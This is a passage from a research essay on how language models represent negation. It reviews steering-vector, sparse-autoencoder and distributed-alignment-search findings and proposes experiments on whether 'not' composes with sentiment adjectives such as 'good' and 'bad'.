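The natural sentences are 216 items adapted from an existing translation benchmark, in all four languages. The figures for random vectors are medians over five vectors. They rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. The difference between the columns makes sense, because a disturbance can make a model drop a "not" but is unlikely to make it insert one.

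A single feature from a sparse autoencoder worked about as well in some models. In Gemma-3-4B, one feature added or removed negation in 91% to 97% of cases across the four languages. That feature fires mainly on the negating word, while the Llama-3.1-8B feature fires mostly on later words in negated sentences.

Translation, however, does not require much composition. A model can translate "He is not happy with the price" by carrying over "not" and "happy", without working out how unhappy the man is. The high success rates show that the vector controls whether the model treats the sentence as negated, but they don't show how negation affects the sentiment of "happy".

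The examples closest to sentiment come from Chinese sentences that the models translated with an English opposite, such as "dissatisfied" or "unwilling", instead of "not". The researchers found 44 such cases, and subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 30 of them. With Qwen3-4B, for instance, a man who was "dissatisfied" with taking the high-speed train became "satisfied" with it. The Chinese original uses the words for "not satisfied", so cancelling the "not" can explain this change without a separate shift from negative to positive sentiment.

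### What a separable "not" direction shows

In all of these models, "not" seems to add something similar to many different words. Llama's activations for negated and plain phrases separate along roughly one direction when plotted in two dimensions. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, Yoon and colleagues found that the changes negation caused at the last token had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean. Subtracting that mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

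Adding a fixed vector for "not" in one layer leaves the slope at 1 in that layer, so it cannot reverse the sentiment of both "good" and "bad" there. Later layers can still respond to the combination of the vector and the word, so the model as a whole need not be lexical. For example, in the recurrent Yelp classifier, the shift caused by "not" changed the effect of the next word.

Averaging over 150 pairs mostly discards any part of the change that depends on the negated word, so a strong shared direction is not evidence against composition in the same layer either.

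Steering could distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher would add the negation vector to "The film was also good" and "The film was also bad" in an early layer, then measure the sentiment activation in every later layer. Because the same vector is added to both sentences, the slope must be 1 in the layer where it is added. If the slope falls below zero in a later layer, the later layers must have combined the vector with the adjective.

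Models do perform the kind of calculation needed when they reason about events. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models one or more statements and asked whether a claim was true, false or undetermined. The statement "John did not visit PlaceA" makes the claim "John visited PlaceA" false and the claim "John did not visit PlaceA" true. Adding "not" to the statement therefore switches the answer from true to false for the first claim and from false to true for the second, which no fixed score for "not" can reproduce. If +1 stands for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, the answer depends on the product of the statement's value and the claim's value.

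They used distributed alignment search on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct and found a 64-dimensional part of the activations that behaves like this product. When the statement and claim concerned the same event, replacing that part with values from another prompt gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. Scrambling it lowered accuracy by 50 to 64 percentage points more than scrambling a random part of the same size. They had fitted the 64-dimensional part only on "did not", but it also worked for "never" and "failed to".

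Qwen3-8B also distinguished relevant uses of "not" from irrelevant ones. The model received three statements, only one of which was about the claim. Adding or removing "not" in that statement changed the logit difference between true and false by 14.29 on average, compared with 0.39 for an irrelevant statement.

Doan and colleagues do not claim that the models literally multiply. When the events match, the part they found is indistinguishable from the decision between true and false, and it did not transfer reliably between prompts with matching and non-matching events. They also chose models that could do the task, and only three of the seven they tested were over 85% accurate on every behavioural test. Even so, these two models compute something that reverses in both directions when "not" appears, so if they failed to reverse sentiment, the cause would not be a general inability to reverse.

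### From categories to evaluations

The prompts in *How Language Models Process Negation* include ones about animals, tools, programming languages and countries. Negation in such prompts often leaves a few clear alternatives. Something that is not a gas at room temperature is usually a solid or a liquid, so a model can represent "not gas" as "solid" and do well. "Not good" leaves a wider range of possible meanings, and people usually take it to mean something milder than "bad".

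Finding that a model constructs a meaning for "not good" would therefore not show which meaning it constructs. It might construct "bad", with a slope near −1, or "mediocre", with a slope near 0. The method behind the 80% figure couldn't distinguish these, because its instructions allow direct opposites as well as anything incompatible with the negated word, so "terrible" and "average" would both count.

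The token position where the model constructs the meaning of a negated phrase may also differ between factual prompts and reviews. The factual prompts end where the model has to name an answer, so it is useful for the middle layers to move information about the negated phrase to the last token. In an ordinary review, "not good" may be followed by a comma or another clause. Models do collect sentiment information at commas, but it is unknown whether they also construct the meaning of the negated phrase there.

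Shortcuts may also work differently for sentiment. A model could get "not bad" right by relying on an association with the whole phrase, even though an association with "bad" alone would give the wrong answer. This is another reason to test rare combinations such as "not dismal".

Nobody appears to have traced these components on evaluative adjectives. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert come closest by studying the prompt "This movie is not" in GPT-2, but the prompt ends before the adjective that "not" would negate. The translation study includes sentences such as "He is not happy with the price" but doesn't measure their sentiment.

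Researchers could test this in Llama-3.1-8B by fitting a sentiment direction near layer 14 and projecting the attention output at the end of a sentence onto it. They would compare "The film was good" with the same sentence using "bad", "not good" and "not bad". If attention delivers the combined meaning of the phrase, "not bad" should score above "not good". If it only suppresses the adjective, "not good" should still score above "not bad", but by less than "good" scores above "bad". If it delivers the adjective unchanged along with a marker for "not", the two gaps should be equal.
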